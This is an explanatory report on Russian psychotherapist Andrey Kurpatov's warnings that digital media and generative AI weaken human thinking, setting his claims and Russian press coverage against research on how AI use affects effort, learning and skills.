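# Andrey Kurpatov's warnings that ChatGPT and generative AI will weaken human thinking

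## Who Kurpatov is and what he said about digital media before ChatGPT

Andrey Kurpatov is a Russian psychotherapist, author and broadcaster. By 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he had a name for the mental decline he blamed on consuming too much information. Since 2023 he has reportedly extended the warning to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request.

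He remains a familiar expert in the Russian press. Svetlana Zaytseva (2026), in *Опыт, который лечит. Почему специалисты все чаще выбирают психологию* ("Experience that heals"), an article for the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* on people who retrain as psychologists, introduces him as a physician-psychotherapist. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, called him a "renowned scientist" when it announced his appointment to one of its laboratories. The bank credited him with more than a hundred scientific papers, a system of behavioural psychotherapy and a "thinking methodology", and said he was also president of the Higher School of Methodology. Sberbank was praising its own new recruit, and its announcement lists none of the papers.

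### The Sberbank laboratory

Banks.am's *Sberbank to create an emotional bond with users of its ecosystem* (2019) reported on 12 February that Sberbank was setting up a Neuroscience and Human Behaviour Laboratory in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, with Kurpatov as its scientific director. Lev Khasis, then first deputy chairman of the bank's executive board, wanted the laboratory to help build an emotional connection with everyone who used the bank's products, and called that connection the basis of the bank's competitiveness. Khasis also mentioned Kurpatov's experience of running "complex media projects".

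In his own statement for Sberbank, which contained no warning about screens, Kurpatov said that the human factor had never mattered more than in the move to a digital economy. He added that people now expected more personal service and that big businesses were starting to see the need for scientific knowledge about behaviour.

He still appears to hold the post. Sber's *Neuroscience and human behavior Lab* page (Sber is the bank's shorter brand name) lists him as Chief Research Officer. The page is undated, but its copyright line runs to 2026. That is decent evidence that the listing is current, but not proof, because companies often renew such lines automatically. Searches found no announcement of his departure.

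Much of the laboratory's work is commercial. Its data centre looks for behavioural traits in customer data, which the bank uses to personalise messages and improve its recommendation and scoring systems. Its research centre sorts people into three types, "centrist, constructor, reflector", and studies them with equipment including eye trackers, brain scanners and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The laboratory also produces SberQ, which assesses current and potential senior managers.

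Sberbank also develops AI. It lists a Practical Artificial Intelligence Center and a machine-learning research department alongside Kurpatov's laboratory. The center, also known as Sber AI Lab, works on recommender systems, software agents and large language models, the type of program that underlies ChatGPT. Kurpatov therefore has a senior research post at a company that builds the kind of technology he warns about. This does not show why he gives the warnings, which could embarrass the bank as easily as help it.

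### The Davos talk and the earlier books

Kurpatov's best-known warning from this period is a talk he gave in January 2020 at Sberbank's business breakfast in Davos, the Swiss town that hosts the World Economic Forum. Searches found no recording, transcript or established press report of the talk, so this report can't reliably describe how he thought constant consumption affects attention, what he said thinking requires of the brain, or what he predicted for children and society. Searches also found no reliable text of his 2019 book *The Fourth World War*, so it is unclear whether he was already writing about AI that year.

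Other people's accounts describe two of his ideas, and the better documented is "information pseudo-debility" (*informatsionnaya psevdodebilnost*). Nikolai Uzlov credits Kurpatov with the term in a 2020 essay in a Russian neurology journal, *Психопатология как культурная парадигма* ("Psychopathology as a cultural paradigm"). He cites Kurpatov's 2018 book, whose title translates as *Halls of the Mind. Kill the Idiot in You!* *Debilnost* is an old Russian psychiatric word for mild intellectual disability, and "pseudo-" marks a condition that only resembles it.

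Uzlov defines a person with information pseudo-debility as someone who shows signs of dementia because they consume too much information. Their development falls far behind, their memory worsens, they become absent-minded and they have little self-control. It is unclear how much of this wording is Kurpatov's and how much is Uzlov's. Doctors distinguish intellectual disability, which begins while a child is developing, from dementia, which is the loss of abilities a person once had, but the definition combines them. It would cover both a teenager who never learned to follow a long argument and an adult who no longer can, though the causes and remedies might have little in common.

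The other idea is "digital autism". *Цифровой (информационный) аутизм и его последствия* ("Digital (informational) autism and its consequences"), an undated memo for parents from School No. 21 in Nizhnevartovsk, quotes Kurpatov's definition without naming the occasion. He describes a state in which people cannot keep up long psychological contact with one another and take no interest in anyone else's inner world. The school's subtitle goes further and warns that virtual life makes people stupid and cruel, but there is no sign that Kurpatov wrote it. The memo presents his term to parents as if it were settled medical knowledge.

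Others had made similar comparisons before him. Uzlov describes Alan Kirby's idea of "pseudo-autism". Kirby, a British cultural critic whose 2009 book argued that digital technology had ended the postmodern era, thought that the internet, mobile phones and video games let people get by on text and avoid personal contact. As support, Uzlov reports that the number of autistic children rose at least tenfold within a decade. This is poor evidence, because doctors have widened the definition of autism and look for it more often, which raises the count regardless of how children use their phones. Autism is also a developmental condition that begins in early childhood, so an adult who loses the habit of long conversation has not become autistic.

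### Digital dementia

Uzlov treats information pseudo-debility as a counterpart of "digital dementia", a popular label for mental decline blamed on digital devices. He says scientists in South Korea first described digital dementia in 2007, when they noticed that more and more teenagers who used gadgets had memory loss, poor attention, depression and weak self-control. For this he cites a popular book by the German psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer rather than the Korean research itself.

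Spitzer did more than anyone to spread the label in Europe. His book *Digitale Demenz* appeared in the summer of 2012 and, as he recalls in his ten-year retrospective, *Zehn Jahre Digitale Demenz* (Spitzer, 2022), provoked a storm of outrage. Critics objected that no data proved a link between using digital media and dementia. The retrospective's subtitle, "from shitstorm to mainstream", suggests that he feels vindicated. Opinion may well have moved his way, but that doesn't answer the critics' objection about the lack of data.

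Such data would be hard to get. Dementia is mostly a disease of old age, and the teenagers of 2007 are now in their thirties. Researchers would have to follow heavy and light users for decades and separate the effect of the devices from those of schooling, income and health. The lack of proof therefore doesn't show that the devices are safe, but it does mean that the word "dementia" was chosen for its force, years before anyone could have observed the disease in the people it was meant to describe.

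Uzlov uses the term partly figuratively. His essay pairs each era of Western culture with a mental illness, such as neurosis with the modern age and schizophrenia with the postmodern age, and treats digital dementia as another diagnosis that people give to society. The symptoms he lists are those of what Russian writers call "clip thinking", which is quick, visual and fragmentary, whereas conceptual thinking is slow, logical and critical. Clip thinking is a style of thought that a person can have without being ill. Yet a few lines later Uzlov calls information pseudo-debility a "medical term" for a mental disorder, without citing any medical classification that contains it.

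Neznanov, Kotsyubinsky and Kotsyubinsky (2025), in *Информационная психиатрия* ("Cyberpsychiatry" in the journal's English version), reviewed how psychiatry handles the effects of the internet. The two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, include no diagnosis for problematic use of the internet, social networks or digital media, except for gaming disorder. Both manuals set out criteria for gaming disorder, but the diagnosis has drawn criticism because it might stigmatise professional players.

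The review lists other gaps relevant to Kurpatov's terms. Researchers have not clearly distinguished useful from pathological use of digital products. They do not know whether anxious and depressed teenagers use social networks more than their peers. Nor has anyone proved that heavy use of digital technology causes mental illness in children and adolescents. A clinician trying to diagnose information pseudo-debility would have no agreed threshold for "too much" information or test for the condition.

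These admissions carry more weight because Neznanov and colleagues are themselves critical of the internet. Neznanov heads the Bekhterev centre, a national psychiatric research institute in Saint Petersburg, and the article argues that the internet makes whole societies more anxious. It starts from a claim close to Kurpatov's, that there is often more information than the brain can organise or digest. But it argues that this excess unsettles shared norms, and that people become disoriented and turn to myths and conspiracy theories for relief. The damage it describes is anxiety and irrational belief, and a person could suffer both with memory and intelligence intact. The journal ran the article in its "Debating club" section, and the article's causal explanation is also a hypothesis.

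### The brain science, and a different kind of worry

Kurpatov's claims had some basis in the research of the time. A few months after the Davos talk, Hoehe and Thibaut (2020) introduced ten articles on technology and the brain in *Going digital*. They saw ample evidence that digital technology may influence brains and behaviour, for better or worse, and pointed to brain scans showing physical differences in early childhood and adolescence. Such scans usually show only an association. Children who spend hours a day on screens may also sleep less, or have parents with less time for them, and a scan cannot show which of these came first.

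Evidence supports the general claim that what people do with digital devices can affect the brain, but the inference that this leads to a distinct condition resembling intellectual disability or autism is Kurpatov's own. He was working in a culture that rewards such inferences, and brain vocabulary can make a claim sound better tested than it is. Solovyova and Skvorchevsky (2025), in *Нейронауки в культурном ландшафте позднего капитализма* ("Neurosciences in the cultural landscape of late capitalism"), describe how the language of brain science has spread since the 1990s into neuromarketing, popular psychology and self-help blogs. Kurpatov works in two of these fields, since he writes popular psychology and his laboratory at the bank offers neuromarketing.

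His early terms also concern a different activity from the one that worries AI critics now. Information pseudo-debility, as Uzlov defines it, comes from taking in too much information. The usual worry about chatbots is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to a tool. Someone who writes a shopping list offloads memory, and someone who asks ChatGPT to draft an argument offloads much more. Offloading is common and often sensible because it frees attention for other work, but it does harm if the person later needs an ability that has weakened or never formed.

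Someone may scroll through videos all evening without delegating any work to software, and an accountant who avoids social media may leave every calculation to it. Evidence that endless feeds damage attention would therefore not show that chatbots damage reasoning. A warning about ChatGPT needs separate evidence from people who did a task with the tool and then had to work without it.

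## What Kurpatov has said about ChatGPT since 2023, and how Russian media reported it

Searches found no dated statement by Kurpatov about ChatGPT or any other generative AI, no press coverage of such a statement, and no critic replying to one. The claim that he has extended his warning to generative AI is therefore unconfirmed.

Kurpatov may well have spoken or written about ChatGPT since 2023. The searches covered almost none of the Russian press from 2023 to 2025, and none of his books or his own channels, where a writer and broadcaster would be most likely to set out a new argument. They found only one dated press item since 2023 featuring Kurpatov himself, Zaytseva's article of 31 July 2026 on retraining as a psychologist. Neither its headline nor its summary mentions AI.

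A video of Kurpatov speaking about the harm that gadgets and too much digital content do, especially to children, was recorded in 2020 and went online in 2023, according to a piece of student coursework, which is a weak source. Someone who saw only the upload date could mistake the talk for a comment on ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2020.

It is also impossible to say whether Kurpatov thinks AI is dividing society into people who still think for themselves and people who rely on machines to do it, an idea known as cognitive stratification. That would be a bigger claim than that AI weakens reasoning. If everyone used chatbots and everyone's reasoning declined equally, society would not split. It would split only if some people kept practising reasoning while others stopped, and the gap between them lasted.

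The searches did not specifically cover his views on regulation, so it is unknown what he would limit, for whom, and who would impose the limits. His answer would be of some interest because Sber, where he appears to work, might have to follow them.

### Similar warnings from other Russians in 2026

Several other Russian experts warned in 2026 that AI could weaken thinking. Their warnings show what the Russian press was printing on the subject, but they are not evidence of Kurpatov's views.

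The most specific warning came from Vyacheslav Dubynin, a neurobiologist and professor of human and animal physiology at Moscow State University. The broadcaster RT (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Нейробиолог Дубынин* ("Neurobiologist Dubynin"), that he thinks people who hand too many complex tasks to AI may become less able to do such tasks within a few weeks. RT presented this as Dubynin's opinion, and its summary cites no study. His expertise makes the opinion worth considering, but a figure as exact as "a few weeks" needs measurements to support it. Researchers could test the claim by measuring people's unaided work before and after a month of heavy AI use.

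Vladislav Lektorsky, a philosopher and member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, chairs the academy's council on AI methodology and cognitive research. According to www1.ru's *Schoolchild asked AI* (2026), published on 31 May, he said that pupils increasingly go to neural networks for ready-made answers and may get used to not analysing information themselves. (In Russian media *neiroset*, "neural network", is the everyday word for any AI chatbot or image generator.) He thought the problem was already visible in education. But he described how pupils use the tool, which doesn't establish how it affects them, and some of those who now ask ChatGPT for an answer would once have copied it from a classmate.

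Lektorsky's warning also appeared in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The entry, *Russian Academics Warn AI Use May Harm Children's Critical Thinking* (2026), treats the harm as a plausible future one, with no actual incidents reported. It also mentions the danger that children will accept false information from chatbots. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence to what Lektorsky said.

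Neuropsychologist Kira Makarova said that memory and concentration suffer if people hand their work over to AI completely, because they no longer need to hold a thought for long. Vera Lavrentyeva (2026) reported her comments on the state news site Vesti on 12 November, in *Нейропсихолог объяснила, почему нельзя доверять нейросетям всю умственную работу* ("A neuropsychologist explained why you can't entrust all mental work to neural networks"). Makarova's explanation is plausible, but it depends largely on people handing over all the work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then checks it line by line still has to keep the argument in mind.

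In *Argumenty i Fakty*'s *Психолог Деулин заявил о риске интеллектуальной зависимости от ИИ* (2026) ("Psychologist Deulin speaks of the risk of intellectual dependence on AI"), published on 10 September, the psychologist Dmitry Deulin also acknowledged a benefit. He said that AI can relieve people of some routine tasks, but that handing it their thinking can make them less intellectually independent. The two are hard to tell apart, because summarising a long document is routine for an experienced lawyer but may be how a trainee learns the skill.

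### How the headlines compared with the words

Editors often made these warnings sound more certain than the experts had. The www1.ru headline describes a schoolchild who asked AI and "stopped thinking", but Lektorsky was talking about a habit that pupils might form.

Life.ru (2026) made a warning by the psychologist Nikolai Razygraev stronger and changed its subject from expressing thoughts to thinking itself. On 27 October it ran *Чужим умом богат не будешь* ("You won't get rich on someone else's mind") and claimed in the headline that neural networks make people lose the habit of thinking. Razygraev had said only that people who let AI write their letters, greetings and even declarations of love may gradually become less able to express their own thoughts, and may lose their personal style.

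On 4 September, two outlets reported what appear to be the same comments by the physician Andrey Kondrakhin very differently. Olga Safina's (2026) article for Regions.ru was headlined *Нейросеть ворует разум* ("A neural network steals the mind"). In the headline of *Терапевт Кондрахин* ("Physician Kondrakhin"), published about an hour later, RT (2026) said only that a habit of relying on AI may narrow a person's horizons. RT's version is closer to his reported words, that such reliance may harm children's critical thinking. Kondrakhin is a general physician, not a specialist in child development. Much of his complaint, as Safina reports it, is that young people get their information online and don't check it elsewhere, which people were saying about the internet long before ChatGPT.

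Outlets also pick up these stories from one another. Life.ru took Razygraev's comments from *Podmoskovye Segodnya*, Safina took Kondrakhin's from NEWS.ru, and Vesti took Makarova's from *Abzats*. A reader who sees the same warning on three sites may therefore be reading only one expert's opinion. The summaries of the stories about Dubynin, Deulin, Razygraev, Kondrakhin and Makarova each cite a single expert and no one who disagrees.

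Evgenia Zalavskaya (2026) based her article for the technology magazine *Computerra* on a scientific paper rather than an expert's comment. *Точка невозврата* ("Point of no return"), published on 27 September, discusses the spread of AI as a "cognitive virus" that leads to deskilling, in which people lose existing skills through lack of practice. The proposed defence is "cognitive immunisation". The comparison with disease may help readers think about how a habit spreads, but it can't show how much skill anyone has lost. The headline calls the damage irreversible, while the article's summary claims only that dependence is easier to prevent than to reverse. Skills lost through lack of practice can often be recovered, though with difficulty.

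Warnings about AI have also adopted the older term "digital dementia". Yulia Borta (2026), in *Бот вместо мозга* ("A bot instead of a brain"), published in *Argumenty i Fakty* on 17 July, writes that search engines spare people from remembering, navigation tools spare them from studying a map, and AI sometimes spares them from thinking. The article's summary describes digital dementia as the new "diagnosis" for people who depend on these tools, though it is still not a recognised medical diagnosis. Uzlov used the label for teenagers with gadgets, whereas Borta's examples are all cases of cognitive offloading.

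## What studies show about AI use, thinking and inequality

The warning that AI weakens thinking can mean four things: that people make less effort while they use it, that they learn less from a task, that they lose a skill they already had, or that a whole society gets worse at thinking. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. An engineer who lets software do a calculation saves effort and may lose nothing. A student who never learns the calculation has failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. Neither case shows that a country's engineers are getting worse.

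The studies below test this general warning, not any statement by Kurpatov about ChatGPT.

### Effort during a task

The best-known study of mental effort, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), comes from the MIT Media Lab. Its 54 participants wrote essays on topics from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen used no tools. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions and had 20 minutes per essay, while a headset recorded their brain activity by EEG.

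People who wrote without tools showed the strongest "connectivity", meaning that signals from different parts of the scalp were most closely coordinated. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest, and its members also remembered less of what they had written. In the first session, 15 of the 18 had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, and none quoted it correctly. In the third session, six still couldn't quote correctly. By then the group was mostly copying and pasting, which makes the result less alarming, since people have little reason to memorise text they paste.

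The study is also the apparent source of a widely repeated claim that ChatGPT causes a 47% drop in brain activity. In the alpha band (brain rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles a second), Kosmyna and colleagues counted 79 significant connections for the group without tools and 42 for the ChatGPT group, which is 47% fewer. But as Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a "significant connection" here is a link that was significantly stronger in one group than in the other. The counts show how many links were stronger in each group and don't measure how active anyone's brain was.

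Other measures in the paper give different numbers. Total connectivity in the low-beta band differed by about 7%, while connectivity in some low-frequency networks was up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group. None of these figures means that anyone lost connections between brain cells. EEG cannot directly observe those connections, as the health site Peter Attia MD explains in its criticism of the study. Researchers infer connectivity from coordinated activity.

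The final session comes closest to testing a lasting effect, but it is the weakest part of the study. Only 18 people took part. Former ChatGPT users wrote without help, and people who had worked unaided used ChatGPT. The paper's discussion section reports that seven of the nine former ChatGPT users (78%) could not quote anything from their essays, compared with one of the nine people (11%) in the other group. Stanković and colleagues found that, on another page of the paper, the result for correct quotation goes in the opposite direction.

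Participants in that session also chose from topics they had already written about. Former ChatGPT users returned to a subject they had used the chatbot to write about, while the others returned to one they had worked through themselves. The researchers would have needed to set a new assignment to find out whether ChatGPT had weakened anyone's ability. When the people who had started without tools switched to ChatGPT, their connectivity was higher than the ChatGPT group's had been in any earlier session. This suggests that using the chatbot does not always go with weak connectivity, and that it may matter whether a person has thought about the subject first.

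Stanković and colleagues calculate that the experiment, which had 54 participants, needed about 159 to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but 54 is a small number for so many comparisons. They also note that people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used no tool. If relying on a tool were enough to damage memory, the search-engine group should also have done worse.

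The evidence from workplaces is self-reported. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. They found that people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Workers also said they spent less effort on gathering information and producing text, and more on checking the AI's answers and fitting them to the job.

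The survey doesn't show that trusting AI makes people think less. Careful people may trust it less to begin with, and workers may trust it most on easy tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues asked about signs of critical thinking, such as checking an answer against another source, because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. They did not test anyone's ability to do the work alone.

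### Learning from the task

The clearest evidence that AI can reduce learning comes from a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial there with nearly 1,000 pupils. It took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site, and covered four 90-minute maths sessions. Pupils practised with or without AI and then sat an exam without it. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, gives the results for each group:

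| Group | Help during practice | Practice score against control | Exam score against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Textbook and notes | – | – |
| GPT Base | A chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | A chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | Little or no loss |

Both chatbots used GPT-4 and had instructions to act as a maths tutor, but GPT Base would give the answer to pupils who wanted it. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used it as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and guided pupils with hints. A pupil who gets a hint still has to work out the next step, as they must in the exam.

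The tutor version mostly prevented harm. Pupils using it more than doubled their practice scores, but their exam scores did not improve by anything close to that. The trial measured how much maths pupils had learned from a few lessons, not whether they had become worse at reasoning in general.

In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, by contrast, De Simone and colleagues (2025) reported learning gains among pupils who used Microsoft Copilot under a teacher's guidance in after-school English classes. The two trials are compatible, because the Nigerian pupils had a teacher directing how they used the chatbot, as well as additional lessons that might have helped them even without Copilot. The gains therefore show that AI can form part of successful teaching, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a teenager uses a chatbot alone at home.

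In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested an ordinary chatbot without such guidance. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. All the students then took a test without help, and most returned about a week later for another test and another essay, again without AI.

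Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Some of this gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group more often admitted breaking the test rules. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. In a session a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gain was 3.9 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

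How students used the chatbot seems to explain much of the result. Most asked it to explain things, but 9% of those who used it only had it do the work for them. These students' essays scored far above the control group's in the first session, by 1.5 standard deviations. A week later, writing alone, the same students scored slightly below the control group. This fits the Turkish result well, but the group probably had fewer than ten people, and they chose how to use the tool. Less motivated students may have been more likely both to delegate and to forget.

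Experiments that assign people to a way of using AI avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor. In four, those learners later did better on tests than people who used the same tool without the steering. In the other two, steering made no clear difference to what students knew. Across 14 other studies of AI and learning, the average gain in test scores was 0.19 standard deviations. So AI does not generally prevent learning, at least under the conditions researchers usually create.

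Those conditions may be too favourable. Contractor and Reyes gave all students the same amount of time, and most used all of it. At home, a student who finishes early with ChatGPT can stop working. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on screen.

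Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, and did not detectably change among fifth graders. On placement tests, the time fell only when students were unsupervised. If students had simply become faster at word problems, they should have been faster under supervision too.

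Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at supervised questions that tested what students had retained. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students had answered correctly before, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that share to about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting answers from AI.

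This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of AI is reducing what students learn. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, but the findings are hardly favorable to its product. A bigger reason for caution is that nobody recorded which students used AI, so the link between delegated homework and poorer retention is an inference. The retention analysis also uses only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

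Some of the damage may be to motivation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people did worse on their own and gave up more readily, particularly if they had used the AI to get direct answers. The remaining problems probably felt harder or less worth the trouble without the help, since people are unlikely to lose the ability to reason so quickly. The effect could still matter a good deal if it happened every day, but the experiments were too short to test this.

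*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse after the researchers removed it. How much reasoning they had still done themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked for help. This is a useful correction to warnings that count hours of AI use, though people who found the puzzles hard may also have asked for more help, which could partly explain their worse results.

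### Loss of an existing skill

Deskilling is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to show that people once had a skill and lost it because of AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The article's subheading overstates the evidence when it says that studies show such reliance degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers.

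The main medical study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at several centres before and after the introduction of AI that helps to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. This software analyses images and is not generative AI. Working without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Patients would have reason to worry if the doctors' own skill had fallen by that much.

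*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections to the study by Budzyń and colleagues. It included only 19 doctors. The patients examined before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though both probably should have if doctors had become worse at spotting growths. The study is a good reason to run a better one, with a comparison group of doctors who never get the AI.

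Studies of programmers often examine how AI affects learning new skills, rather than whether it erodes existing ones. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, reports that the experiment had 52 participants. These developers failed to learn something new, but the experiment did not show that they had forgotten how to program.

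The longer studies from 2026 don't settle the matter either. Rani and colleagues followed people who used an AI in dialogue for four weeks, about as long as the neurobiologist Vyacheslav Dubynin thinks it may take people to begin losing abilities. Participants did better with help, but their accuracy before receiving it did not detectably improve from week to week, and their accuracy on new questions just after using the AI declined. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group working without AI over the same weeks. Participants might have been getting bored, and a comparison group would have shown whether people without AI declined too.

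*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) goes further, claiming to have found "skill erosion" over three rounds of data collection. The share of participants who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65.2%, and by the last round 74% consulted it on difficult problems. But its argument relies on how confident people felt about solving problems and checking answers, which can fall because they have become less able or because they have learned how often they were wrong. Without a test of the skill itself, the rise in AI use shows only that people had more opportunity to become dependent.

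### Decline across a society, and who gains

None of these studies shows that AI is making a whole society worse at thinking. To show that, researchers would need to test representative samples of people without letting them use AI, repeat the tests for years and rule out other causes. The ALEKS records come closest because they cover so many students over so long a period. But they are about only one subject, and people can get worse at word problems without getting worse at judging a politician's argument.

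Research on unequal gains from AI is only indirect evidence about cognitive stratification, because much of it measures what people produce while they have access to AI. If a chatbot lets a weak writer produce a report as good as a strong writer's, the gap in what each can write alone may still stay the same, or grow if the weak writer stops practising.

Some results suggest that AI can help people with less skill or education catch up. Contractor and Reyes report that Cruces and colleagues (2026) found that adults with less education kept some of their improvement when they later did a task without AI. Tsipursky describes a field study in which inexperienced employees also seemed to retain what they had learned with AI. These findings are stronger evidence against stratification than a rise in AI-assisted output would be, because they concern what people could do afterwards.

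By contrast, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This counts against the hope that AI will train beginners, because the juniors had more to learn. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth remembering.

Judgement may also explain why, in a study by Otis and colleagues (2026), an AI business mentor helped stronger entrepreneurs in Kenya but made weaker ones do worse, with no effect on average. *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that such results depend on who has to judge the AI's output. If users must judge it themselves, those who already know the subject should benefit most. In a university course where experts had checked the AI-made study materials and students never had to prompt a chatbot, the gains went mainly to the lowest-attaining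 students. The study compared them with students who did not receive the materials, but did not assign students at random, so the explanation needs further testing.

If it is right, AI does not by itself make society more stratified. Schools and employers could reduce the risk by checking materials for beginners, or increase it by leaving beginners to sort good answers from bad. Experience with earlier technology gives some reason to expect the risk to increase. Hansen and Reich (2015) found that students from richer neighbourhoods were more likely to enrol in and complete free online courses, even though anyone could take them.

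The split may also depend more on habits than on social group. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that among Chinese secondary students, the exam losses from AI were concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as classmates who didn't use it scored the same as those classmates. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI at Middlebury mostly raised scores in the middle of the range and left the top and bottom largely unchanged. They followed a selective group of students for only a week, so their results are weak evidence about whether gaps in unaided thinking will widen across a country over many years.
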